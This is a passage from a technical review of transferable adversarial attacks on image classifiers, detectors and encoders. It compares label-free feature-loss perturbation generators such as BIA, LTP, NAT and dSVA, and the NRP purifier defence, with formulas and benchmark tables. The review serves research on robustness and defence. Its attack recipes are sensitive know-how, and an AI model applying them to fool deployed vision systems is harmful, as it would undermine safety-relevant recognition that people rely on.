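The same loss also works on networks that have no classes. Mopuri and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera, and the share of pixels meeting a standard accuracy threshold fell from 82.9% to 46.0%. They computed this perturbation on the depth network itself, so the result does not show transfer from a classifier.

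Mopuri and Garg came closer to testing a change of categories. They computed perturbations on ImageNet networks and applied them to the same architectures trained on Places-205, which has 205 scene categories. On VGG-16, the fooling rate changed by 3.96 points for their attack, Fast Feature Fool, and by 18.89 points for UAP. They concluded that their attack depends less on the training data than UAP does.

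UAP, the label-dependent perturbation, probably still fooled more images than Fast Feature Fool after the change of categories, even though its fooling rate changed more. Mopuri and colleagues list a fooling rate of 77.8% for UAP on the ImageNet version of VGG-16, and a drop of 18.89 points from there would leave about 59%. Fast Feature Fool started at 47.1% on VGG-16, so it reached at most about 51% on the scene classifier.

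Data-free patterns also transferred much worse than perturbations computed for each image. In the 2018 tests by Naseer and colleagues, the data-free Fast Feature Fool left Inception-ResNet-v2 with 76.1% accuracy, while NRDM, which computes a perturbation for each image, left it with 13.6%. Both attacks disturbed VGG-16's features without labels and with the same budget. Adapting the perturbation to the image therefore seems to matter a lot, though the attacks also differ in their layers and losses.

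### Training a defence on label-free perturbations

Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds adversarial examples to a model's training data. It protects only the model being trained, and it depends on that model's categories because it generates the examples with a cross-entropy attack. Naseer and colleagues instead trained a separate network, the neural representation purifier (NRP), to clean images before they reach the victim model. The purifier's training examples come from SSP, which needs no labels, so one purifier can protect classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks without retraining.

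Training used 25,000 unlabelled images from MS-COCO. SSP perturbs each batch of clean images using a fixed VGG network, and the purifier learns to restore the originals by minimising three losses. The first measures the distance between the VGG features of the clean and purified images, the second compares their pixels, and the third comes from a critic network that learns to distinguish purified images from clean ones. The feature loss trains the purifier to reduce the same distance that SSP increased, and without it, training failed to produce a useful defence.

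According to the paper's abstract, NRP reduced the success rate of TI-DIM, a strong attack computed here on four surrogates together, from 82.6% to 31.9%. The 82.6% is the attack's success rate against an earlier defence, the high-level guided denoiser (HGD), not against an unprotected model. Against another earlier defence, the same attack had a success rate of 74.5%. In all these tests, the victim model behind the defence was an ensemble adversarially trained network, which already had some resistance.

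NRP also worked across tasks. CDA lowered Mask R-CNN's detection score to 8.1 at a budget of 16, and the purifier raised it to 50.3. On clean images, the purifier lowered the score from 59.9 to 54.4. Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a similar purifier and computes perturbations through it. The success rate on the ensemble adversarially trained network was at most 18.8%, compared with 47.7% without NRP. However, this attacker could not use the purifier that protected the victim.

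The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is less favourable to NRP. It compares NRP with HGD, randomised smoothing (which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote), DiffPure (which cleans images with a diffusion model) and an adversarially trained model. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent at a budget of 16, so lower numbers mean a better defence. LTP and DSVA are perturbation generators trained with feature losses, LTP on a classifier and DSVA on self-supervised encoders.

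| Attack | NRP | HGD | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 58.5 | 17.9 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 58.3 | 42.0 | 41.4 | 28.8 | 19.9 |
| MEF | 81.6 | 86.7 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| CDA | 70.8 | 94.8 | 42.1 | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| LTP | 69.8 | 97.3 | 41.1 | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| DSVA | 15.3 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 33.2 | 46.9 |

NRP was the weakest of the five defences against MI-FGSM and DIM. It did better than HGD against MEF and the three generators, but every attack in the table except DSVA succeeded against it more than half the time. The success rates include images that a defended model gets wrong without any attack, which probably explains much of the roughly 40% for adversarial training. Such errors can't explain most of NRP's high rates, since DSVA succeeded against it only 15.3% of the time.

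The difference from the 2020 results may be partly due to the victim model, because an ordinary classifier behind a purifier adds less protection than an adversarially trained network does. The results for LTP and DSVA also show that training a purifier on feature perturbations doesn't protect equally well against every feature attack. NRP stopped most perturbations from self-supervised encoders but few from a classifier's features, even though it was trained on perturbations of a classifier's features.

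## Perturbation generators trained on features instead of labels

A feature loss can also train a perturbation generator. The best-known example is Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA). Zhang and colleagues designed it for an attacker who has only the ImageNet photographs and some ImageNet classifiers, doesn't know the victim model's images or categories, and can't query the model.

### How BIA trains its generator

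BIA's generator has the same architecture as CDA's, and Zhang and colleagues trained both for one pass through the ImageNet training images. An ImageNet classifier with fixed weights computes the features of the clean image $x$ and the generator's clipped output $x'$ at a middle layer $L$. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to lower the cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

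$$\min_\theta \; \frac{h_L(x') \cdot h_L(x)}{\|h_L(x')\|\,\|h_L(x)\|}$$

In VGG-16, $L$ is the third pooling layer. It comes directly after conv3.3, which worked best for SSP. The loss contains no label, and the trained generator can perturb a photograph of anything.

Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the features. Halving all three of the goldfinch's features, $(1, 0.5, 1)$, leaves the similarity at 1, whereas keeping only the red breast, $(0, 0.5, 0)$, lowers it to 0.33. VGG-16's features at this layer are never negative, so the similarity can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if no feature is active in both images. The generator therefore has to suppress the features that the clean image activates or activate others much more strongly. As with SSP's distance, the gradient is zero when $x' = x$, but a generator with random initial weights changes the image from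 the start, so training needs no added noise.

### Random normalisation and attention

Before its first layer, an image classifier subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ from the pixel values and divides them by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Other datasets have a different brightness and contrast from ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues varied both during training. Their random normalisation transforms the clean and perturbed images in the same way before the surrogate receives them:

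$$\mathcal{RN}(x) = \sigma \cdot \frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

The values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are drawn from normal distributions with means 0.50 and 0.75, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The surrogate's own normalisation cancels $\mu$ and $\sigma$, leaving $(x - \mu')/\sigma'$. Since ImageNet's $\sigma$ is about 0.23, the surrogate receives images with roughly 30% of their usual contrast, and the perturbation shrinks by the same factor. The generator is therefore trained on images with unusual contrast, but it also has to disturb the features with a weaker signal, and either could explain an improvement.

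With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ordinary data augmentation weakened the attack. Random cropping, flipping and colour changes raised the average accuracy after attack on bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 58.71% to 62.29%, while random normalisation lowered it to 47.78%.

The second refinement, domain-agnostic attention, concentrates the loss on the parts of the image where the features respond most strongly. A middle layer consists of $C$ feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Averaging the maps gives one weight per position:

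$$\mathcal{A}^L = \frac{\left|\sum_{i} [h_L(x)]_i\right|}{C}$$

The loss then becomes the cosine similarity between $\mathcal{A}^L \odot h_L(x')$ and $\mathcal{A}^L \odot h_L(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the features at each position by that position's weight. Because the weight multiplies both sets of features, a position with twice the average activation of another counts four times as much in the dot product. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the weights, which are computed without class labels, are strongest on a car, and a network trained on car models produces a similar map.

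### Results on seven other datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on seven datasets besides ImageNet. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers) are coarse-grained, with broad categories and small images. The other three are fine-grained, with many similar categories of one kind of object: 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 types of aircraft. Each fine-grained dataset had three victim models, built on ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101. The perturbation budget was 10, and every image-by-image attack took the same 100 steps of size 4.

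The table gives average accuracy after attack in percent.

| Attack | Fine-grained, VGG-16 surrogate | Fine-grained, ResNet-152 surrogate | Coarse-grained, VGG-16 surrogate | Coarse-grained, ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.85 | 90.85 | 85.42 | 85.42 |
| PGD | 84.30 | 79.81 | 74.16 | 77.75 |
| DIM | 71.49 | 64.96 | 71.55 | 72.65 |
| CDA | 69.94 | 57.36 | 65.97 | 65.92 |
| Dispersion reduction | 86.25 | 83.25 | 69.34 | 73.10 |
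| SSP | 66.49 | 66.51 | 67.23 | 70.80 |
| BIA | 51.07 | 47.08 | 59.94 | 64.59 |
| BIA with random normalisation | 43.17 | 38.67 | 57.30 | 61.98 |
| BIA with attention | 40.65 | 41.60 | 59.66 | 64.76 |

BIA did best with both surrogates, but the other label-free attacks did not consistently beat the label-dependent ones. Against the fine-grained classifiers, dispersion reduction was even weaker than PGD. It was also weaker on its own surrogate, VGG-16, leaving it with 20.95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.49% for PGD and 0.95% for SSP. Flattening the features apparently didn't disturb them enough at this budget, so the attack's poor transfer is weak evidence about the effect of using labels.

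SSP beat CDA on fine-grained victims with VGG-16 as the surrogate, but lost to both CDA and DIM with ResNet-152. SSP and BIA differ by about 15 points with VGG-16 and 19 with ResNet-152. Neither attack uses labels, so this gap must come from other differences, such as the trained generator, the distance measure or the choice of layer.

Changing the victim's categories has the clearest effect when DenseNet-169 is the surrogate. The ImageNet column below gives the average over six classifiers other than the surrogate.

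| Attack | ImageNet | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| DIM | 12.5 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| CDA | 14.4 | 65.1 | 61.9 |
| SSP | 16.3 | 70.9 | 48.7 |
| BIA | 13.0 | 66.7 | 29.2 |

On victim models with the same classes as the surrogate, all four attacks were within four points of each other. On the fine-grained victims, BIA was almost 33 points ahead of CDA, although the two generators had the same architecture, training images and number of training passes. So CDA's weakness on the fine-grained victims can't be a general lack of strength. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DIM was stronger than BIA on the six other ImageNet models (21.1% against 28.7%) but about 20 points weaker on the fine-grained ones.

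This is some of the best evidence that the usual classification losses suit victims with the surrogate's own categories. It doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two losses also apply at different depths. The coarse-grained results are also less clear, because CDA was slightly ahead of BIA overall even though one of the four datasets consists of digits, which aren't among ImageNet's classes. On the digits alone, BIA was stronger, leaving 86.12% accuracy against CDA's 88.76%.

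### Which labels the baselines used

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they chose the ImageNet labels that PGD and DIM need for the victims' images. If they used pseudo-labels, which can be nearly arbitrary for an unfamiliar bird, better labels might have made both attacks somewhat stronger.

CDA avoids this problem because its loss needs labels only while the generator trains, and the training images were ImageNet photographs, which fit the surrogate's classes. Yet with VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA did little better than DIM on the fine-grained victims. The trained generator perturbs the victim's images without labels, so badly chosen labels for those images can't explain why CDA fell so far behind BIA.

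### Victims that may have started as ImageNet classifiers

The fine-grained victim models may share features with the surrogates even though their categories differ. Bird classifiers, like many detection and segmentation networks, usually start from ImageNet weights and keep many of the features learned there. An attack on an ImageNet model's middle layers could then transfer because both networks were trained on ImageNet, rather than because the features are useful for images in general.

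Two details suggest that Zhang and colleagues' victim models started from ImageNet weights, although the paper doesn't say so. The bird classifiers reached about 87% accuracy with only about 30 training images per species, very few for training a ResNet-50 from scratch. They also normalise images with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. The coarse-grained classifiers use different values and were probably trained from scratch.

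If shared ancestry matters, BIA should have less of an advantage over CDA on the coarse-grained victims. Averaged over the four surrogates, BIA's lead was about 17 points on the fine-grained victims and 5 on the coarse-grained ones. VGG-19 was an exception, with a lead of about 5 points on the fine-grained victims and 14 on the coarse-grained ones.

A more revealing test, in an appendix to the paper, uses a bird classifier built on ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues trained both generators on about 5,800 bird photographs and attacked models for all the other datasets. For the fine-grained datasets, the figures below are averages over the victim models built on SENet154 and SE-ResNet101.

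| Victims | No attack | CDA | BIA | BIA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 86.7 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 23.9 |
| Car models | 93.2 | 74.4 | 68.3 | 6.1 |
| Aircraft | 92.0 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet | 74.2 | 51.0 | 44.2 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 0.3 |
| STL-10 | 77.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 | −0.9 |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.1 |

BIA has a clear lead on every group of victims made up of ImageNet classifiers or models probably derived from them, and almost no lead on the other groups. Shared ImageNet training would produce this pattern, but so could image resolution, because the last four datasets have much smaller images. Testing BIA on bird and car classifiers trained from scratch on large photographs would separate the two explanations.

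*PGA* (2026) attacked ImageNet models using surrogates that had no common ancestor with them. The surrogates learned from scratch from 4,000 unlabelled images of either paintings or flowers. Against nine convolutional victims at a budget of 16, the painting surrogate gave average success rates of 47.1% for CDA, 54.0% for BIA and 56.4% for LTP, another generator with a feature loss. The flower surrogate gave 45.9%, 54.1% and 46.1%. Middle-layer losses can therefore keep an advantage over CDA without a common ancestor, but it was smaller than on the fine-grained victims, and LTP's advantage almost vanished with the flower surrogate.

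These surrogates were trained with SimSiam, a self-supervised method, so CDA had no labelled categories to use either. The remaining gap between CDA and BIA in this test comes more from the layer and the form of the loss than from any use of labels. Attention and random normalisation also no longer helped on paintings, with success rates of 54.0% and 52.7%.

According to Jalwana (2025), transfer attacks that supposedly assume nothing about the victim often rely on its training dataset or its number of classes. If the bird classifiers did start from ImageNet weights, BIA's generator was trained on the same images that had shaped their early layers.

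### Other distances and frequency bands

LTP, which Nakka and Salzmann introduced in 2021, maximises the squared distance

$$\|h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x')\|_2^2$$

between clean and perturbed features. Unlike cosine similarity, this distance also grows when the features merely become stronger or weaker. In VGG-16, LTP uses the first convolutional layer after BIA's pooling layer. The two attacks have almost the same average accuracy on the nine fine-grained victims, 49.91% for LTP and 51.07% for BIA, so the measure of distance seems to matter little here. The averages do hide some differences: LTP left the ResNet-50 aircraft classifier with 15.90% accuracy and BIA left it with 28.92%, while BIA was about four to six points stronger against SE-ResNet101 on all three datasets.

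Later work added to BIA's loss. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) is based on the idea that some spatial frequencies vary more than others between kinds of images. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Yang and colleagues regard the band in between, which carries much of an object's shape, as the one that varies least.

FACL-Attack changes the training in two ways. First, it adds random noise to each training image and multiplies the low and high frequencies by random factors. Second, it splits the clean and perturbed images into a middle band and a combined low and high band, computes features $z$ for each, and minimises

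$$\cos(z_{\text{mid}}, z'_{\text{mid}}) - \cos(z_{\text{low/high}}, z'_{\text{low/high}})$$

along with BIA's original loss. The first term pushes the middle-band features apart, and the second keeps the others together, so the generator doesn't spend its budget on them.

The randomisation alone lowered the fine-grained average from 51.07% to 46.24%, the new loss alone to 45.36%, and the two together to 44.05%. The random factors varied by only 1%, while the noise affected every band, including the middle one, so the noise may account for much of the gain from randomisation. Yang and colleagues compared their attack with plain BIA but not with its two refinements, both of which had already done better on these victims with the same surrogate and budget.

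### One generator for each neuron

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined which features the earlier generators disturb. They call each feature map a "neuron", and the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacks has 512 of them. LTP left about 424 largely unchanged. It disturbed one neuron heavily and a handful of others moderately, and the most disturbed neurons all responded to similar circular textures. LTP and BIA also produced nearly the same circular pattern on every image. A loss over a whole layer can therefore produce a narrow attack, which works only if the victim model is sensitive to that kind of texture.

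NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron $j$ to maximise the distance for that neuron alone, $\|h_\ell^j(x) - h_\ell^j(x')\|_2^2$. Fully training 512 generators would take too much compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled another ImageNet model, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40.

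NAT's query budget is the number of versions of an image, each from a different generator, that the attacker can send to the victim model at test time. The order of the generators is fixed in advance, and the attack counts as successful if at least one version fools the victim. On the nine fine-grained classifiers, average accuracy was 40.94% with one query, 17.97% with ten and 12.38% with forty.

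Only the first figure is comparable with the 50.93% for BIA and 70.67% for CDA in the same tests, since those attacks had one attempt. The extra queries help much less than independent attempts would, because there are some images on which most of the generators fail. If each of ten attempts had the first generator's success rate and their failures were unrelated, accuracy would fall to about 0.01%.

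Even with one query, NAT was not the strongest attack on every victim. On birds, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 36.52%, while LTP lowered it to 23.56%. NAT was stronger against SENet154, lowering accuracy to 37.64%, compared with 52.57% for LTP. The results also depended on the model used to rank the generators. With forty queries, average fine-grained accuracy fell to 9.5% when they were ranked on ResNet-152 and to 13.6% when they were ranked on DenseNet-121. Nakka and Alahi warn that this comparison may favour ResNet-152 because all nine victims derive from ResNet.

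In their tests on ImageNet classifiers, the advantage of feature losses depends on architecture. The table gives average fooling rates in percent for VGG-16 generators. GAP trains its generator with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| CDA | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| BIA | 64.8 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
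| LTP | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| NAT, one query | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

On convolutional networks, both attacks on whole layers beat the two label-dependent attacks. On transformers, LTP did worse than both label-dependent attacks, and on the mixed group CDA beat BIA. All these victim models have the same categories as the surrogate, so the table doesn't test transfer to a different label space. It does show that a middle-layer loss doesn't always improve transfer between architectures.

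GAP and CDA were also about equally strong on the fine-grained victims in these tests, at 69.78% and 70.67%, but Yang and colleagues reported a much weaker GAP, at 79.30%. Nakka and Alahi had to train their own GAP generators, so the benefit of CDA's modified loss seems to depend on how well the ordinary cross-entropy generator was trained.

### A generator that stays consistent

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the generator's training but not the attack loss. The method works with both label-dependent and label-free losses, so it is a useful check on how much of the gap between them comes from labels.

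The method keeps a second copy of the generator, the "teacher", whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the trained generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t = 0.999\,\theta'_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

The generator has six residual blocks, in which most of the perturbation takes shape. An extra loss compares the features $g_\ell$ in the first two blocks with the teacher's features $g'_\ell$:

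$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{2} w_\ell\,\max\big(0,\ \tau - \cos(g_\ell, g'_\ell)\big)$$

The penalty applies only when the similarity falls below the threshold $\tau$, and the weights $w_\ell$ are learned. The averaged teacher produces the final adversarial examples.

The next table gives average accuracy after attack on the nine fine-grained victims, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

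| Attack | Original generator | Consistent generator |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | 69.94 | 54.82 |
| LTP | 49.91 | 40.76 |
| BIA | 51.07 | 47.11 |
| FACL-Attack | 44.05 | 41.78 |

CDA improved the most, by about 15 points, and its deficit to BIA shrank from 19 points to 8. CDA's labels, class head and loss stayed the same, so better generator training removed more than half of a gap that could easily be mistaken for an effect of using labels.

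Jeong and colleagues attribute the gains to the object's outline, which the generator's early blocks preserve better than the later ones. They measured how well each block's features separated the object from its background, and how much this varied between blocks. The variation fell for five of the six attacks they tested. For LTP it rose from 2.59 to 2.98, yet LTP's transfer improved more than that of any attack except CDA, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Averaging the weights may matter more than preserving the outlines. For BIA, using the averaged teacher without the consistency loss lowered accuracy from 51.07% to 48.46%, about two thirds of the total gain.

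With a VGG-16 surrogate and one attempt per image, the lowest average accuracies from 2025 and 2026 are 40.94% for NAT and 40.76% for LTP with the consistent generator. BIA with attention had already reached 40.65% in 2022. The choice of surrogate matters more than any of these refinements. With DenseNet-169, the same version of BIA lowered accuracy to 20.75%. Using several surrogates also helps. Plain BIA lowered the accuracy of the SENet154 bird classifier to 52.99% when Zhang and colleagues trained it against VGG-16 alone, and to 29.15% when they trained it against four ImageNet models at once.

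Jeong and colleagues also attacked two segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer, and two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The scores below measure region overlap for segmentation and mean average precision for detection, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| CDA | 25.6 | 20.2 | 32.8 | 26.3 |
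| CDA, consistent generator | 25.2 | 20.3 | 32.0 | 25.7 |
| LTP | 23.7 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| LTP, consistent generator | 22.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| BIA | 23.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| BIA, consistent generator | 22.1 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 20.7 |

The consistent generator changed these scores by at most 2.5 points, far less than it changed CDA's results on birds and aircraft. BIA was stronger than CDA against both detectors and DeepLabV3+, but CDA was more than five points stronger against SegFormer, so CDA had the better segmentation average. Feature losses had a large advantage against fine-grained classifiers but not against segmentation models, even though the segmentation models perform a different task and don't share the surrogate's label space.

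## Surrogate models trained without labels

BIA and LTP don't use labels in their losses, but labels still influence the attacks because the surrogate models learned to separate ImageNet's classes. Using a self-supervised encoder as the surrogate removes this influence. It doesn't reliably improve transfer, which also depends on how the encoder learned and which of its features the attack disturbs.

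### Learning features without classes

Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph. The alterations are random crops, flips, blurring and colour changes. Many methods also push the features of different photographs apart, as if every image were a class of its own. SimSiam uses only the matching pairs. For two versions $x_1$ and $x_2$ of a photograph, it maximises

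$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(p(h(x_1)),\,h(x_2)) + \cos(p(h(x_2)),\,h(x_1))\big],$$

where $p$ is a small extra network and training treats the second entry of each cosine as a constant. Masked image modelling instead hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.

Neither method needs categories, but in contrastive learning the choice of alterations can still narrow the features the network learns, as class labels do. If one version of the goldfinch photograph is yellow and the other grey, the network learns to give them similar features, which then depend less on plumage colour. An attack on these features would get little signal from colour, much as the cross-entropy attack got none from bill length.

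### Contrastive training for an attack

In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted SimSiam to produce a better surrogate. They dropped alterations closely tied to colour, such as conversion to grey, and put a filter in front of the network during training to remove fine detail. They call this contrastive spectral training. The attack uses the network without the filter.

CDTA computes a perturbation for each image by maximising

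$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{\|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|h_\ell(x)\|_2} - \cos(h(x'), h(x)).$$

The sum covers several depths of a ResNet-50, and $h$ is the final output. Dividing by the length of the clean features stops layers with large values from dominating. The attack also transforms the image randomly at every step and smooths the perturbation.

The victim models were four architectures for each of four datasets, all trained from scratch. The table gives average success rates in percent at a perturbation budget of 16. The last three rows show results for the same attack on ResNet-50 surrogates trained in different ways.

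| Attack | Comic books | Flowers | Bird species | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 70.3 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| CDA | 74.4 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 88.5 |
| SSP | 52.6 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 64.1 |
| BIA with attention | 67.6 | 19.0 | 41.3 | 83.5 |
| CDTA's attack, label-trained surrogate | 66.6 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
| CDTA's attack, ordinary SimSiam surrogate | 26.1 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 40.9 |
| CDTA's attack, spectrally trained surrogate | 83.8 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 |

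The ordinary SimSiam surrogate did worse than the label-trained one against all 16 victims. Changes to its training, still without labels, raised its success on birds from 17.8% to 81.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better balance between shape and texture, but they report no measurement of it. They also didn't train a label-based classifier with the same filter, so the modified surrogate's lead over the label-trained one may come from the filter rather than the absence of labels.

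BIA's large earlier lead over CDA was against bird, car and aircraft classifiers that probably started from ImageNet weights. Here, where the classifiers did not start from those weights, CDA beat BIA on all four datasets, by 16 points on birds. This supports the suspicion that shared ImageNet training produced much of BIA's lead. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues used published generators without stating their surrogates. They also blurred the generators' outputs, as CDA's own implementation does, which may have favored CDA.

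### Attacking keys and queries

Wu, Tan and colleagues trained a perturbation generator, dSVA, against two vision transformers (*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, 2025). A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a list of features, called a token, for each patch. An extra class token collects information about the whole image. Every layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to get attention weights, which determine how it mixes the values.

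The two encoders learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. DINO, which Wu and colleagues classify as contrastive, learned to match a teacher network's output for a different view of the same photograph. MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO's features to describe overall shape and MAE's to describe local texture, so disturbing both should do more damage than disturbing only one.

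For each encoder, the basic loss is the same cosine similarity that BIA uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \cos(F(x), F(x')).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, and $F$ for the keys of DINO or the queries of MAE at the second-to-last layer. Attacks on the whole tokens transferred less well, especially with MAE. Keys worked best for DINO in the tests, which is a better reason for choosing them than the one Wu and colleagues give. They say that the student's view acts as the query and the teacher's as the key. This confuses two meanings of the words, since the queries and keys within an attention layer come from the same image.

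An optional weighting concentrates the loss on patches that receive much attention from the class token. With $H$ attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights, and $a_h$ for the class token's weights in head $h$, the attention map is

$$S = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h.$$

The loss for one encoder weights both sets of features, as BIA's attention does:

$$\mathcal{L} = \cos\big(F(x) \odot \gamma S,\; F(x') \odot \gamma S\big).$$

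The map comes from the clean image. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 100, but a common factor cancels in a cosine, so only the relative weights in $S$ can matter. The relative weights would also cancel if the loss used a separate cosine for each patch.

The joint version trains one generator against both encoders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

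### Separating the loss from the surrogate

Wu and colleagues also trained CDA and BIA against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels that has the same architecture as their DINO and MAE encoders. All the generators had the same design and were trained for one pass through ImageNet's training images. The table gives fooling rates in percent on ImageNet victims at a budget of 10. Swin-B is a transformer, and the last column gives the average rate over six convolutional networks, five transformers and one network of another type.

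| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | All 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | DenseNet-169, label-trained | 87.63 | 26.88 | 64.3 |
| BIA | DenseNet-169, label-trained | 86.07 | 17.36 | 54.8 |
| CDA | ViT-B/16, label-trained | 74.32 | 62.13 | 75.6 |
| BIA | ViT-B/16, label-trained | 21.83 | 8.89 | 26.1 |
| dSVA | DINO | 57.59 | 33.05 | 65.1 |
| dSVA | MAE | 78.07 | 47.38 | 66.4 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 81.70 | 59.83 | 79.5 |

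In the two ViT-B/16 rows, replacing CDA's label-dependent loss with BIA's label-free one lowered the average fooling rate by almost 50 points. The same change lowered it by about 10 points on DenseNet-169, so how well a loss works depends heavily on the surrogate. BIA's design came from convolutional networks, and Wu and colleagues don't say which transformer layer they used for it. A poor choice of layer could explain much of the drop on ViT-B/16.

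A separate ablation holds dSVA's loss fixed and changes the surrogate. Attacks using DINO or MAE, both trained without labels, transferred better to every victim than attacks using the label-trained transformer. The attention weighting helped the versions with a single self-supervised encoder but made the label-trained version worse.

CDA, a label-dependent attack, used the label-trained transformer and was about 10 points ahead of dSVA with DINO and 9 points ahead of dSVA with MAE. dSVA beat CDA on only one of the 12 victim models with DINO and on two with MAE. With both surrogates, dSVA was 4 points ahead of CDA on average but behind it on Swin-B. CDA had only one surrogate, so training it against two transformers would make the comparison fairer.

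Self-supervised features looked somewhat better against six ImageNet models trained on adversarial examples. The average fooling rate against these models was 61.1% for CDA on ViT-B/16, 63.1% for dSVA with DINO and 73.3% for the joint version.

### Results on other categories

An appendix to the dSVA paper tests the bird, car and aircraft classifiers that Zhang and colleagues used for BIA. The next table averages the success rates over the three datasets for each victim architecture. It shows CDA and BIA with their best surrogates, and dSVA without its attention weighting.

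| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | All nine victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 90.4 | 59.1 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| dSVA | DINO | 55.0 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| dSVA | MAE | 35.3 | 49.8 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 64.4 | 79.1 | 67.1 | 70.2 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of roughly 6% across domains, but compared with BIA's best surrogate, the joint version leads by only about two points across these victims. It is 20 points stronger against SENet154 and 26 points weaker against ResNet-50. MAE alone did no better than CDA.

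The attention weighting had no consistent effect. It lowered the joint version's average slightly, from 70.2% to 69.8%. In versions with more closely spaced patches, it raised the joint average from 57.5% to 68.0% but lowered DINO's from 61.9% to 39.3%.

BIA remained stronger on small images of common objects. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 39.04% of CIFAR-10 images and 68.25% of CIFAR-100 images, while dSVA reached at most 26.87% and 55.53%. On house numbers, the best results were almost equal, at 12.88% for dSVA and 12.79% for BIA. On STL-10, dSVA led by about two percentage points.

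These tests include no version of CDA or BIA trained against ViT-B/16, so every comparison between dSVA and the other attacks changes the architecture and training as well as the loss. Only the tests on victim models with ImageNet's own categories compare the losses with architecture and training held fixed.

### Encoders with unknown later uses

Developers often take a published encoder and add their own classifier, segmentation model or search system. An attacker who has the encoder may not know what the developers added. Attacking such a system is easier in one respect than attacking an unknown model, because the surrogate, the encoder, is part of the victim. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) distinguishes the two cases as cross-task and cross-model transfer.

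Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked encoders by turning their features away from the original direction. They first subtract the average features $\mu$ of a set of training images, then minimise

$$\cos(h(x') - \mu,\; h(x) - \mu).$$

Subtracting the mean matters if the features of all images share a large component. For example, the features $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, they point in opposite directions. In practice, the subtraction helped only slightly, lowering accuracy after attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE and from 5.6% to 5.4% for DINO. As written, the algorithm starts at the clean image and, like NRDM, needs added noise or rounding errors to move away from it.

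The main comparison used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, with classification and segmentation models trained on top of it. The task-specific attacks had access to those models. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale.

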